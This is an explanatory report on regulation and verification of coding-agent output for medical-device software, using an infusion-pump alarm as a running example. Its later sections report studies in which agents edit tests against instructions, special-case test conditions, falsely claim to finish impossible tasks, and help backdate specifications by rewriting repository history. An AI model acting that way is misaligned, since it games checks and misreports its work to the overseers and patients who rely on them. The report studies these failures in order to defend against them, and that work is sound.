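Under clause 4.4, the company decides only whether it can justify keeping a particular version in use. It might decide that it can, for instance because nurses check the line every few minutes anyway, and still record the function's 30-second wait as a defect. The next developer or agent would then know not to treat the wait as a precedent. A team that treats old code as the authority would instead write 30 seconds into the specification.

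Some old behaviour does enter the requirements this way. IEC notes that the gap analysis should make sure the requirements include the risk controls already in the old software. For the pump, the company would ask whether the repeat alarm after muting protects patients and, if so, write it down as a requirement. The company would adopt it because of its effect on risk, not merely because the code does it.

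The tests are the weak point because a test record must refer to expected results, and a company with no usable requirements may be tempted to take those results from the existing code's behavior, as characterization tests do. This would be a poor reading of the standard, which describes system testing as testing the software requirements, but someone has to check where the expected results came from to catch it.

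The rationale applies to only one version, so if an agent changes the alarm module, the company can't rely on it for the changed software. The change goes through the normal maintenance process, including analysis of the request, any development activities the change makes necessary, and the usual checks before release. The company has to judge how much of the undocumented code around the change needs attention, because the standard refers to repeating activities that the company may never have carried out for legacy software.

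Clause 4.4 doesn't apply to the port. The new pump has never been on the market, so its software isn't legacy software, no matter how much of it an agent takes from the old module. The new alarm has to go through the ordinary development process for its own safety class.

### The second edition

These rules will probably stay in force for several more years. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported that the current working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft. The group was preparing a second committee draft, and the institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029.

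The drafts would extend the standard from medical devices to other health software, such as fitness apps. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), two levels of rigour would replace the three classes, with Level I roughly matching Class A and Level II matching Classes B and C. Members of a German committee have discussed letting manufacturers keep something like the old distinction between B and C in their development plans. An earlier draft's chapter outline kept the legacy route under a new number. Any of this could still change, so a team adopting coding agents now should plan around the 2006 text and its 2015 amendment.

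### What FDA asks to see

To get FDA's permission to sell the new pump, a company submits documents about its software. FDA's 2023 guidance recommends either a Basic or an Enhanced set. The Enhanced set applies if a software flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Unlike IEC, FDA assesses this risk before taking any risk controls into account, so an independent pressure switch might lower the pump's IEC safety class but wouldn't reduce the documents FDA expects.

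Both sets include the risk management file, the software requirements, system test results with expected and observed outcomes, a version history, and a list of unresolved defects with their effect on safety. The Enhanced set adds the detailed design, unit and integration tests, and complete plans for maintenance and configuration management. Each requirement should be traceable. In FDA's example, a numbered hazard links to a numbered requirement, then to a design item and to unit, integration and system tests.

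An agent could generate all these numbers and links in an afternoon, after the code is finished. According to the guidance, which predates such agents, design records that a company creates retrospectively, or long after the work, could raise concerns about whether it controls its design process. The dates in the repository would show the order in which the company wrote the requirement, the code and the link.

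The guidance is not binding, but the quality regulation behind it is. Since 2 February 2026, that regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 by reference. The old text required a mechanism for dealing with conflicting requirements, while ISO 13485 directly prohibits conflicts between design requirements. FDA considers the two sets of rules substantially similar overall, so a company still can't leave conflicting values, such as 10 and 30, in its approved requirements. Neither text directly covers a conflict between a requirement and old code, which is a matter for verification.

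### Which rules cover a coding agent

FDA has separate rules for the software in a device and the software a company uses to run its factory and quality system. It published guidance on factory and quality-system software in September 2025, then replaced it with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), dated the day after the new regulation took effect. The 2026 guidance explicitly covers AI tools and recommends that companies match their checks to the risk of each use. It gives no recommendations for verifying or validating the device's own software.

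The same agent can therefore fall inside or outside the guidance, depending on its task:

| What the agent does | Does the 2026 guidance apply? |
|---|---|
| Writes the pump's alarm module | Not to the module, which is device software; IEC 62304 and the premarket guidance apply to it |
| Tests the software that runs the assembly line | Yes, as a supporting tool, usually at lower risk |
| Logs complaints and routes corrective actions | Yes, generally not at high risk |
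| Maintains official quality records | Yes, because it is then part of the quality system |
| Decides with little or no human review whether a finished pump is acceptable | Yes, generally at high risk |

The amount of human checking can change the risk. In one FDA example, a company rates software that orders and delivers materials as an intermediate risk because a qualified person checks the materials before use. If the software also does the checking, the risk becomes high.

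The first row does not settle how a company should treat the agent as a development tool. The guidance mentions development tools, but its examples concern tools for production and quality system software. One could argue that design is also a quality system process and that an agent automates part of it. The cautious course is to check everything the agent writes, as aviation regulators expect with an unqualified tool.

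IEC 62304 is more helpful here. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must control the tools and settings that could affect the software, such as the compiler version. A natural reading would include the model version, the agent software and the instruction file. The 2015 amendment also requires the manufacturer to identify the kinds of defect that its programming technology may introduce, and to document evidence that they don't cause unacceptable risk. For a team that uses coding agents, these include faults copied from nearby code.

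### What regulators have said about code written by AI

As of early December 2026, none of FDA, the European bodies that assess devices, or the committee behind IEC 62304 appears to have published guidance specifically on device code written by AI. Their statements mostly concern AI inside the device. FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is about generative AI devices. An earlier FDA summary defines these as devices in which generative AI is integral, so a pump running ordinary code written by an agent wouldn't qualify. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from Team-NB, the association of the European assessment bodies, also addresses AI in or as a medical device.

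The nearest case involves a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. FDA sent the company a warning letter in April 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). Arnall Golden Gregory's *Won’t Get Fooled Again* quotes FDA as saying that a company using AI to draft documents must review them for accuracy and compliance. The letter doesn't apply to device code, but the same principle would make sense for ALM-7 if an agent had drafted it.

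Consultants have begun to fill the gap with their own advice. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that no code is compliant in itself, whoever wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence around it. This agrees with FDA's guidance and IEC 62304. Innolitics also tells teams to treat the specification as the source of truth.

Its worked example is harder to reconcile with that rule. In it, cardiologists have used a model to write a prototype that detects early heart failure. The engineers begin by documenting the requirements with them, treating the prototype as a statement of what the cardiologists want. The cardiologists can expose faults in the prototype by explaining what the software should detect and how often it may be wrong. But if they only describe what the prototype already does, the requirements will inherit its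 faults.

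## Can trace links hold an agent's code to its requirements?

Under aviation and medical device rules, companies are expected to link their code to its requirements. A coding agent can put a requirement number on every line it writes with almost no extra work. But if the agent gets a function wrong, the same agent also writes the link between that function and its requirement.

Let R be the project's set of requirements, C the set of pieces of code (files, functions or lines) and L the set of trace links, each a pair (r, c). From these sets alone, a program can list:

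- **missing code:** requirements in R with no link to anything in C
- **unexplained code:** pieces of C with no link to anything in R
- **false citations:** links to a requirement that is not in R

The program only compares names, without interpreting the requirement or running the code. This makes the checks fast and repeatable, but they can't find much beyond the three lists.

An agent can write trace links as it codes, or a tool can recover them from finished code. A build gate, an automated check that every change must pass before it enters the shared code, can then reject code that has no link.

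### Which specification the links lead to

Much of the recent work on links comes from spec-driven development. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes this as writing a specification before an AI writes the code, and then treating it as the source of truth for both people and AI. She notes that the definition is still in flux and distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What happens to the specification | On the pump |
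|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team writes it for one task and may then discard it | A link in the alarm code may lead to a document that no longer exists |
| Spec-anchored | The team keeps it and updates it as the feature changes | The next change starts from the same document |
| Spec-as-source | People edit only the specification and never touch the code | To change the wait, someone edits the specification and the agent rewrites the module |

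Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but many did not make clear what should happen to the specification later. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) applies her levels to the three tools she reviewed. It classes Amazon's Kiro as spec-first because its specifications disappear once a feature ships, GitHub's Spec Kit as aiming to be spec-anchored but spec-first in practice, and Tessl as between spec-anchored and spec-as-source. The tools may have changed since Böckeler tried them in September 2025. Trace links need a specification that is kept after the task ends, so the pump maker needs at least the spec-anchored level.

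A team can also call a specification the source of truth when nobody has approved it. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Is This Code Mine?* that in Spec Kit the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it. If the pump team worked this way, the agent might restate ALM-7 in its own words, and the links in the code would lead to the agent's version. It would be safer for the draft to cite ALM-7 by number and version.

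### An agent that cites its requirements

Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, tested a strict form of linking, in which the agent adds a comment to every non-trivial line of code naming the requirement behind it, such as REQ-003.1.2. A program then collects all the requirement numbers in the code and removes those that appear in the specification:

false citations = numbers cited in the code \ numbers in the specification

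Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 Python tasks and GLM-5-turbo did 50, each three times under each of four conditions, producing 840 implementations. One condition required citations, and another used the same specification without them. The other two used the formats of Spec Kit and a similar framework, OpenSpec. Panda then planted code that no requirement called for, such as an extra function, import or cache. The altered programs still passed all their tests.

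With citations, the check caught 86.4% of the planted code in the Claude study and 88.0% in the GLM study, and it raised no false alarms on 210 unaltered programs. In the other conditions, it caught none of the planted code.

These figures are less impressive because they were predictable. Most of the planted lines cited requirement numbers that Panda knew did not exist, such as REQ-099.1.1, so a search for nonexistent numbers was bound to find them. The check missed planted lines without a citation, and Panda recommends a further check for those. The zeros occurred because the program has nothing to compare when code has no citations.

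The 210 unaltered programs may be more informative. Neither model invented a requirement number in any of them, so the check would have found nothing in ordinary work. An agent that has to cite a requirement on every line may pick the nearest real one. If it copied the old pump's repeat alarm and labelled it ALM-7, the code would pass the check.

Citations also made the code less consistent from one run to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs fell from 0.745 to 0.535 for Claude and from 0.644 to 0.510 for GLM. Panda attributes this to the agent's choices about where to place each citation. But the comparison ignored comments, so the code itself must have varied more, and the study doesn't establish why. With GLM, the effect was large on easy tasks and not significant on hard ones.

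For the pump, the greater benefit is probably that a text search for ALM-7 finds every line marked as implementing it. When the board changes the limit, the agent has a list of places to look.

An agent's record of its work can also differ from the work. Tao and Ishikawa (2026), in *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair*, had a system repair 300 reported bugs and keep notes at each stage. The notes were complete in 71.3% of cases. Where the researchers could compare the notes with the patch, only 62.8% of patches contained the function or other code element that the notes named as the target. They matched names as text, and a good repair may belong somewhere else, so some mismatches are harmless. Still, a reviewer who reads only the notes could be wrong about what the patch changes.

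### Links that show what is missing

Panda's check looks for numbers that don't belong, so it would miss a requirement the agent skipped. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses links to find such gaps. In its example, a tourism system requires an agency to be logged in before it can edit a heritage site. ChatDev, an older framework in which several agents write software together, produced plausible code for this feature but left out the login condition.

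TraceDev divides the work among five agents, one of which, the validator, builds a graph of links while the others work:

1. It splits the requirement into parts, such as entry conditions and steps.
2. A model matches each part to a class, method or message in the design.
3. A conventional parser checks whether the code contains those design elements.
4. The validator reports missing links to the agents that write the design and the code, which get up to three rounds to fill them.

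On 125 use cases from two systems, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's code passed 53.6% and 56.8% of the tests, compared with 23.4% and 24.7% for ChatDev's.

Chen and colleagues also removed one agent at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tourism system. Without the validator, the share of expected functions that a model judged to be present fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the agent that tests the code, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, although the amount of code hardly changed. The links apparently helped the agents include the required functions, and testing apparently made the code work. But removing the validator also removed the rounds of revision it triggers, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

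On the pump, TraceDev might link ALM-7 to a method called `startBlockageAlarm` in the design, and the parser would find that method in the code. The chain would be complete whether the method waited 10 seconds or 30. The graph also doesn't include tests, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Recovering links from old code

The old pump's code has no trace links, so a tool would have to work them out. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) measures how well GPT-5 does this on three Java projects (tourism, healthcare and drones) whose correct links are known.

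The retrieval method picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to a requirement and has the model judge each one. The other methods give the model the whole codebase. In the debate, one agent argues for links, another argues against them and a third decides. Wrong links lower a method's precision, and missed links lower its recall.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Recall on the drone project |
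|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 43.6% | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| One agent, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 25.7% |
| One agent, told to prefer false alarms to misses | 17.8% | 80.9% | 69.7% |
| Debate, with the same instruction | 24.5% | 71.0% | 50.4% |

The drone project is the most like the pump because its requirements are "shall" sentences, while the other two projects use longer descriptions of how people use the system. It also had the lowest recall with every method, though one project isn't enough to tell whether the format was the reason. With the third method, the agent proposed 1,499 links for the drones, of which 274 were right, and missed 119 other correct links.

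GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may well do better, but at these rates people have to check the results. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) likewise treats recovered links as candidates for an analyst to confirm.

Whether missed links or wrong links matter more depends on what the team uses the links for. If the board changes ALM-7 and the team needs to find all the affected code, missed links are the bigger problem. Banerjee and colleagues favour recall for this kind of reason. If the team is looking for code that no requirement explains, wrong links do more harm, because a single one can make a leftover file look as if a requirement explains it. When more than four in five proposed links are wrong, an unreviewed list could hide most of the leftover files.

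A perfect tool would also link ALM-7 to the function that waits 30 seconds. The link would be correct because that function was written to meet the requirement in the old pump, even though 30 seconds is the wrong wait.

### A gate that runs without a model

Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, describes a gate that enforces such links. Every component has one specification file, which contains its contract (the operations it offers, the conditions that always hold and how it handles errors). The file also lists the component's acceptance criteria, the other components it may use and the code files it owns. The gate then checks, without calling a model, that:

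- the specification files are well formed and fit together
- every import from another component matches a declared dependency, and every code file has an owner
- every component marked "verified" has recorded, passing tests for its acceptance criteria

Suppose the agent copies a routine that sends each pressure reading to the old pump's printer. If the new alarm module imports the printer component without declaring it, the gate blocks the change. The repeat alarm would pass, because it needs no new import and is in a file that already belongs to the alarm component.

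The gate also classifies changes to the specifications. This matters because an agent that can't make the code satisfy ALM-7 might edit ALM-7 instead. The engine accepts a "soft" change automatically and lists it. A "hard" change stays pending until a person accepts it. Work can continue in the meantime, but affected components can't count as verified.

It therefore matters where the 10-second limit appears in the file. A change to a condition in the contract is hard if another component depends on the contract or if the team has marked the component as protected. A change to an acceptance criterion is soft, so if the limit appeared only there, an agent could raise it to 30 seconds and the engine would accept the change without anyone's approval. The pump team should put the limit in the contract and mark the alarm component as protected.

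The engine compares wording without interpreting it, so its classifications are cautious. When a model shortened one specification from 55 lines to 50 without dropping any operation, the engine classed the change as hard.

The gate compares code structure and test records, so it can miss differences in behavior. For example, a function that waits 30 seconds can import the same modules as one that waits 10. Grabowski's claim that the gate makes divergence between specification and code "a structural impossibility" is therefore too strong.

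In his own example, a number-guessing game, all 43 tests passed and so did the gate. A model then compared the project with its written goals and found three gaps. The goals prohibited the game from ever storing anything between runs or using the network, but no test would have failed if it had done either. The contract also left out a prompt and an exit code that were in the goals. After the team fixed these gaps, the model found that nothing showed that the secret number varied. Only the model's review found these problems, and it wasn't very independent, because the same model had written the specifications.

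### When the requirement changes and its number doesn't

In *Spec-Driven Development*, a podcast episode from October 2026, Markus Eisele describes a shopping-cart policy he worked on with IBM Bob, an AI coding tool. He changed a limit in the design from 30 days to 90, but the code stayed at 30. Every requirement number was still linked, and the tests still passed because they expected the old limit.

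The links stayed intact because they connect names. The change altered a requirement's text but not its number, so R, C and L were the same as before.

Suppose the board lowers the pump's ALM-7 from 10 seconds to 5 because the new model is for newborns. The code that waits 10 seconds still cites a requirement that exists, so the link graph is still complete. A test that expects an alarm at 10 seconds also still passes. A team that looked only at its links and test results would conclude that nothing needed doing.

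Recording the requirement's version in each link would help. If the alarm function cites version 3 of ALM-7 and the board approves version 4, a program can list that function for review. The program still can't verify that the review was done properly, since an agent could change the 3 to a 4 without changing the wait. Similarly, Grabowski's engine invalidates recorded test results when later changes are made, but rerunning the old test would restore a passing record because the test would still expect 10.

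A more precise specification doesn't remove this weakness. Eisele also tried formal methods on a Java program that reserves items from an inventory. A model checker, a tool that explores the possible sequences of events in a formal model, found a sequence in which two callers both reserved the last item. A separate proof confirmed an arithmetic rule. Neither the check nor the proof established that the Java code matched the formal definitions, so he still relied on tests and review for that.

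### Projects with a line target

Pinto and colleagues studied what happens to trace links when people have a strong reason to take shortcuts. In a university course, 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to write each specification before its code, and every commit had to name the specification it implemented.

Only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification, but a few very large projects dominate that figure, and the median project's share was about 79%. The share is also a poor measure of the code itself. In the DeliveryFast project, all the added lines came from commits with such a link, yet 99.5% of the final code was generated filler that the application never used. The agent had suggested the filler when a student asked how to reach 100,000 lines.

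The specifications were often weak too. Commits attributed to agents added 69% of the 277 specifications, and 14% of all the specifications arrived in the same commit as the code they described. In one project, 13 of 17 were placeholders with a note that details would follow. A link to one of these placeholders would have passed any check that only tested whether the specification existed.

Another team asked an agent for specifications dated from the project's first day, then rewrote the repository's history, which had contained none, to include them. Pinto and colleagues discovered the rewrite through GitHub's activity log. If the order in which the requirement, code and link were created matters to a regulator, the pump maker should therefore keep evidence of it somewhere the agent can't edit.

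These students had an artificial target, and a device company has better reasons to be honest. But an agent can also meet a manager's target of links for 95% of the code without improving the software.

### The links on the pump

Suppose the pump maker requires a citation for every function and runs all three checks on the ported alarm module. ALM-8 is another invented requirement, for a low-battery alarm.

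| Fault | What the link checks report |
|---|---|
| The agent never wrote the low-battery alarm | ALM-8 has no code |
| The agent copied the repeat alarm as a separate function without a citation | A function has no requirement |
| The agent cited ALM-70, which doesn't exist | A false citation |
| The agent copied the repeat alarm and cited ALM-7 | Nothing |
| The alarm cites ALM-7 but waits 30 seconds | Nothing |
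| The timer restarts whenever the pressure dips, inside a function that cites ALM-7 | Nothing |
| The board lowered ALM-7 to 5 seconds and the code still waits 10 | Nothing, unless the links record versions |

The checks find missing code and code that no requirement explains, because both leave a gap in the links. They can't find code that is linked to the right requirement but behaves wrongly, which an agent is likely to produce when it copies an old function. The restarting timer is the worst case, because the function has a legitimate citation and may even contain the correct number.

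Links can still make these faults easier for a person to find. A program can follow the links from ALM-7 and print the requirement, the function and the test on one page, so that a reviewer sees 10 in the requirement and 30 in the other two. The reviewer then has to ask where the test's 30 came from.

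## Do passing tests show that code follows the specification?

A test has no more authority than its test oracle, the testers' term for whatever determines the expected result. If the expected result of 30 came from the old function, a pass shows only that the new alarm module waits as long as the old one did. A pass is evidence that the module meets the requirement if the expected result is 10 and came from ALM-7. The two tests can be otherwise identical, since both block a simulated line, start a clock and compare the measured wait with the expected one.

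### Where an expected result comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. It sorts the oracles into seven sources of authority, based on what someone could cite to defend a verdict. The pump examples are invented.

| Source of authority | Expected result on the pump | Studies that mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
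| A specification | 10 seconds, because ALM-7 requires it | 35 |
| The current code or its tests | 30, because the newly ported module waits 30 | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 15, because the model believes that pumps usually wait about that long | 17 |
| A person's criteria for this check | A nurse watches the run and decides whether the alarm came soon enough | 7 |
| A separate implementation | Whatever a second, independently written module does | 5 |
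| An earlier version | 30, because the old pump waited 30 | 2 |
| Signs of failure that need no reference | No number, and the test fails only if the module crashes | 0 |

None of the 17 oracles based on current code used an external specification. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that this follows from how they defined the category, so it only checks their sorting. Like a characterization test, such an oracle accepts any fault already in the code. Of all 83 studies, 42 used no external specification.

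Mughal and Bilal also count existing tests as part of the current code, because the systems they reviewed use old tests as a record of what the code does. They call this a coding rule, but some old tests reflect more than the code's behavior. If a tester took the 30 from an earlier approved version of ALM-7, the test is based on a specification, although an outdated one. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether it came from a specification or from the code.

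How a verdict is reached is separate from its authority. "LLM as a judge", a common label for a model that grades output, describes only the method. A model that reads the pump's test log could be comparing it with ALM-7, with a nurse's criteria or with its own assumptions about how pumps behave. A report that "a second agent confirmed the result" is therefore of little use until somebody finds out what that agent compared the result with.

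The research offers limited evidence of how well these oracles work. In 52 of the studies, researchers assessed their oracles by comparing them with known ones, and in only 13 they planted faults to see whether the oracles caught them. So a good score in these studies often means that a generated test resembles an existing one.

### Tests written from faulty code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) reported early evidence that models take their expected results from the code, in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They gave four models correct and deliberately broken versions of code from 24 Java projects. The models judged existing assertions (the lines of a test that compare a result with the expected one) and wrote new ones. Their answers mostly matched what the code did, even when it was wrong. Accuracy was up to 15.4% higher when the tests had names written by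 developers rather than generated by a tool, probably because a name such as `alarmWithinTenSeconds` contains part of the requirement.

The problem has persisted in newer models. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for tasks from three standard Python benchmarks. For each task, they kept at most one faulty program, the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

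Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation where it saw only the task description.

Another comparison used only new conversations and varied what the model received. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Providing only the code lowered it by just another 1.9 points. Models apparently made little use of the description once they could see the code, so an agent with both ALM-7 and the old function in its prompt may make little use of ALM-7.

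Tests written after the code seemed as thorough as tests written from the description alone. For every model, both kinds ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average. The tests written from the description alone often exercised the faulty behaviour less, yet they detected more faults. The difference was probably in the expected results. A test can run the faulty line, get the wrong answer and still pass because the model wrote that answer down as the right one.

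### What happens to such tests later

A wrong expected result does further harm when someone tries to correct the code, because the correction makes the test fail. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* studied this problem in the history of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects.

The researchers took 145 pull requests (code changes submitted for review before merging) and planted small faults in and around the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model had shown a test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the change, the faulty code and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six rounds to get the test to run those lines and pass. The researchers ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty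 and the correct code.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Can't tell the two apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The pump's old 30-second test belongs in the first row.

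Even the second row overstates what test generators would normally achieve, because they usually keep a test only if it passes on the existing code and so would have discarded every test in that row. The researchers kept those tests to see what the usual rule discards. An agent told to "write tests and make sure they pass" is following the same rule.

One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings produced an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred. A reviewer who knew the function would probably find this odd, but someone who saw only a passing test and higher coverage would have no reason to examine the test.

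The researchers then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, replanting the same fault in each version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect the fault, after changes elsewhere made the faulty code crash.

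This persistence is not very surprising, since a fixed test run against the same fault will usually give the same result. It is more worrying that developers' own tests seldom contradicted that result. They failed on the fault at some later point in 36.3% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

The researchers also ran a deliberately harsh simulation in which faults from many pull requests built up in one codebase, with as many as 24 present at once. At the end, the generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them.

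The faults were artificial, and the tests came from one fairly small model that was not given a requirement to consult. A stronger model with ALM-7 in its prompt might do better, but if told to make its tests pass, it might also be better at making them pass.

### When models don't follow the code

There is some evidence to the contrary. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each, based on the developers' fix. Five models turned each requirement into a program that computes expected results. Ma and Eistv compared those results with their own reading of the requirement and with the library's actual behavior.

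For four of the five models, the results matched the requirement more often than the code, while Gemma-3n was about even. DeepSeek-V3 did best, matching the requirement in 88.9% of test cases on average and the code in 85.9%. The gaps are small partly because the requirement and the code agreed 95.8% of the time.

With ten bugs, this is a pilot study. It doesn't really conflict with the earlier results, because the models never saw the code and so could hardly have copied it. The study is better evidence that a model can work from a requirement alone than that it will follow the requirement over the code when given both.

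Models can also disregard code that they do see. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) made small changes to programs' behaviour, such as making a loop run one time fewer, and gave models only the changed version. Many of the tests they wrote still expected the original behaviour, according to the summary in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. The models may have recognised the usual form of the function and tested for that, using their own knowledge as the oracle.

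That is much less useful on the pump than it would be on a broken sorting function. A model learns in training what sorting should do, but not that this company's board chose 10 seconds.

### When the tests contradict the specification

An agent that ports the alarm module also meets tests that other people wrote, including the old one that expects 30. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what agents do when the tests and the task description can't both be right. They started from two existing sets of programming tasks and altered the tests in two ways:

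- In the **one-off** version, a single expected value is wrong. If the description implies that the answer is 2, the test expects 3.
- In the **conflicting** version, a new assertion contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

The instructions gave the description priority over the tests. They told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description. Any pass therefore meant the agent had violated the specification, so the ideal score was zero.

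GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. It passed 76% of the tasks in the one-off version, which is closer to the pump example, where one old test checks for 30 but the requirement is 10. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks in the other set, which consists of self-contained programming puzzles, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of work.

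Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that gave the answer the tests required only under test conditions. One case looks much more like ordinary engineering. The task was to make a database module in the web framework Django use new option names in place of deprecated ones, but the altered test expected the deprecated option to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old preference and cited backward compatibility. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. An agent could also cite backward compatibility to defend the pump's 30 seconds, and a reviewer might well agree.

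The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. When the prompt only asked the agent to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, each cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. The strict instruction to stop and explain lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench tasks, it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

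Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many of the OpenAI models' passes may therefore have come from pressure to finish, since agents without the option had to keep working and received the failed tests back after each attempt.

The underlying tasks also have problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the version of SWE-bench that ImpossibleBench uses because of flawed tests and because models had seen some solutions in training. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that the audit found material issues in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. When a description is vague, an agent has some reason to treat the tests as the fuller account of what people want. But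 that is a weak excuse for passing two contradictory assertions after being explicitly told to stop.

The nearest figures for 2026 models come from related tests, so they don't directly show whether the 54.0% has fallen. On Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases without the warning and 37.5% with it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

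Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

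All of these models now have successors. The rate has both risen and fallen between releases, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in this respect.

### A test author who has not seen the code

The most direct remedy is to have another person or a separate agent write the tests from the requirement, without seeing the code. Under avionics rules, testers already take expected results from requirements, and withholding the code makes it harder for the test author to take them from anywhere else.

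For the pump, the test author would get ALM-7, the names needed to call the alarm module and a simulator for the fluid line. The author would not see the old module, the new module or the old tests, because the author could get the 30 from any of them. The agent writing the module would work in a separate session.

Writing tests in a separate session, without the code, improves them more than a clever prompt does. In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, each of five models wrote better tests this way, with gains of 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests afterwards, did not make up the difference. The separate session can use the same model, so a team can try this without buying a second one.

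The test author still needs some facts from the code, and identifying them takes effort. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined benchmarks that describe a task in words but grade it with tests from the original project. In one of them, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description never gave and nobody could infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. When Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

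A failed test doesn't prove that code violates the specification, either. If the pump's test author calls `startAlarm` but the module's author named the method `soundAlarm`, the test fails even though the alarm is on time. Ma and Eistv avoided this by giving their models the class name and the method's signature, but not its contents. A team can do the same by agreeing on the interface first, but it has to keep behaviour out of that interface, since a constant called `ALARM_DELAY_30S` would reveal the old delay.

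Sorting out the failures is a larger burden, because tests that models write from specifications alone often reject correct code, as Cuadron and Gupta found. For each failure, somebody has to decide whether the code, the test or the requirement is wrong. If the coding agent decides, it can change the test to match its code, and the tests are then no longer separate from the code.

A team can also hide the tests from the agent that writes the code. Zhong and colleagues found that this cut cheating to nearly zero but made agents worse at the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still tailor their code to them. For the pump, the team could let the agent read most of the new tests and hide a few.

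### What separate authors still miss

The better tests in the July 2026 experiment still missed about three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so such tests would miss a smaller share of ordinary mistakes. Even so, having a separate author write the tests does not guarantee that they will catch a fault.

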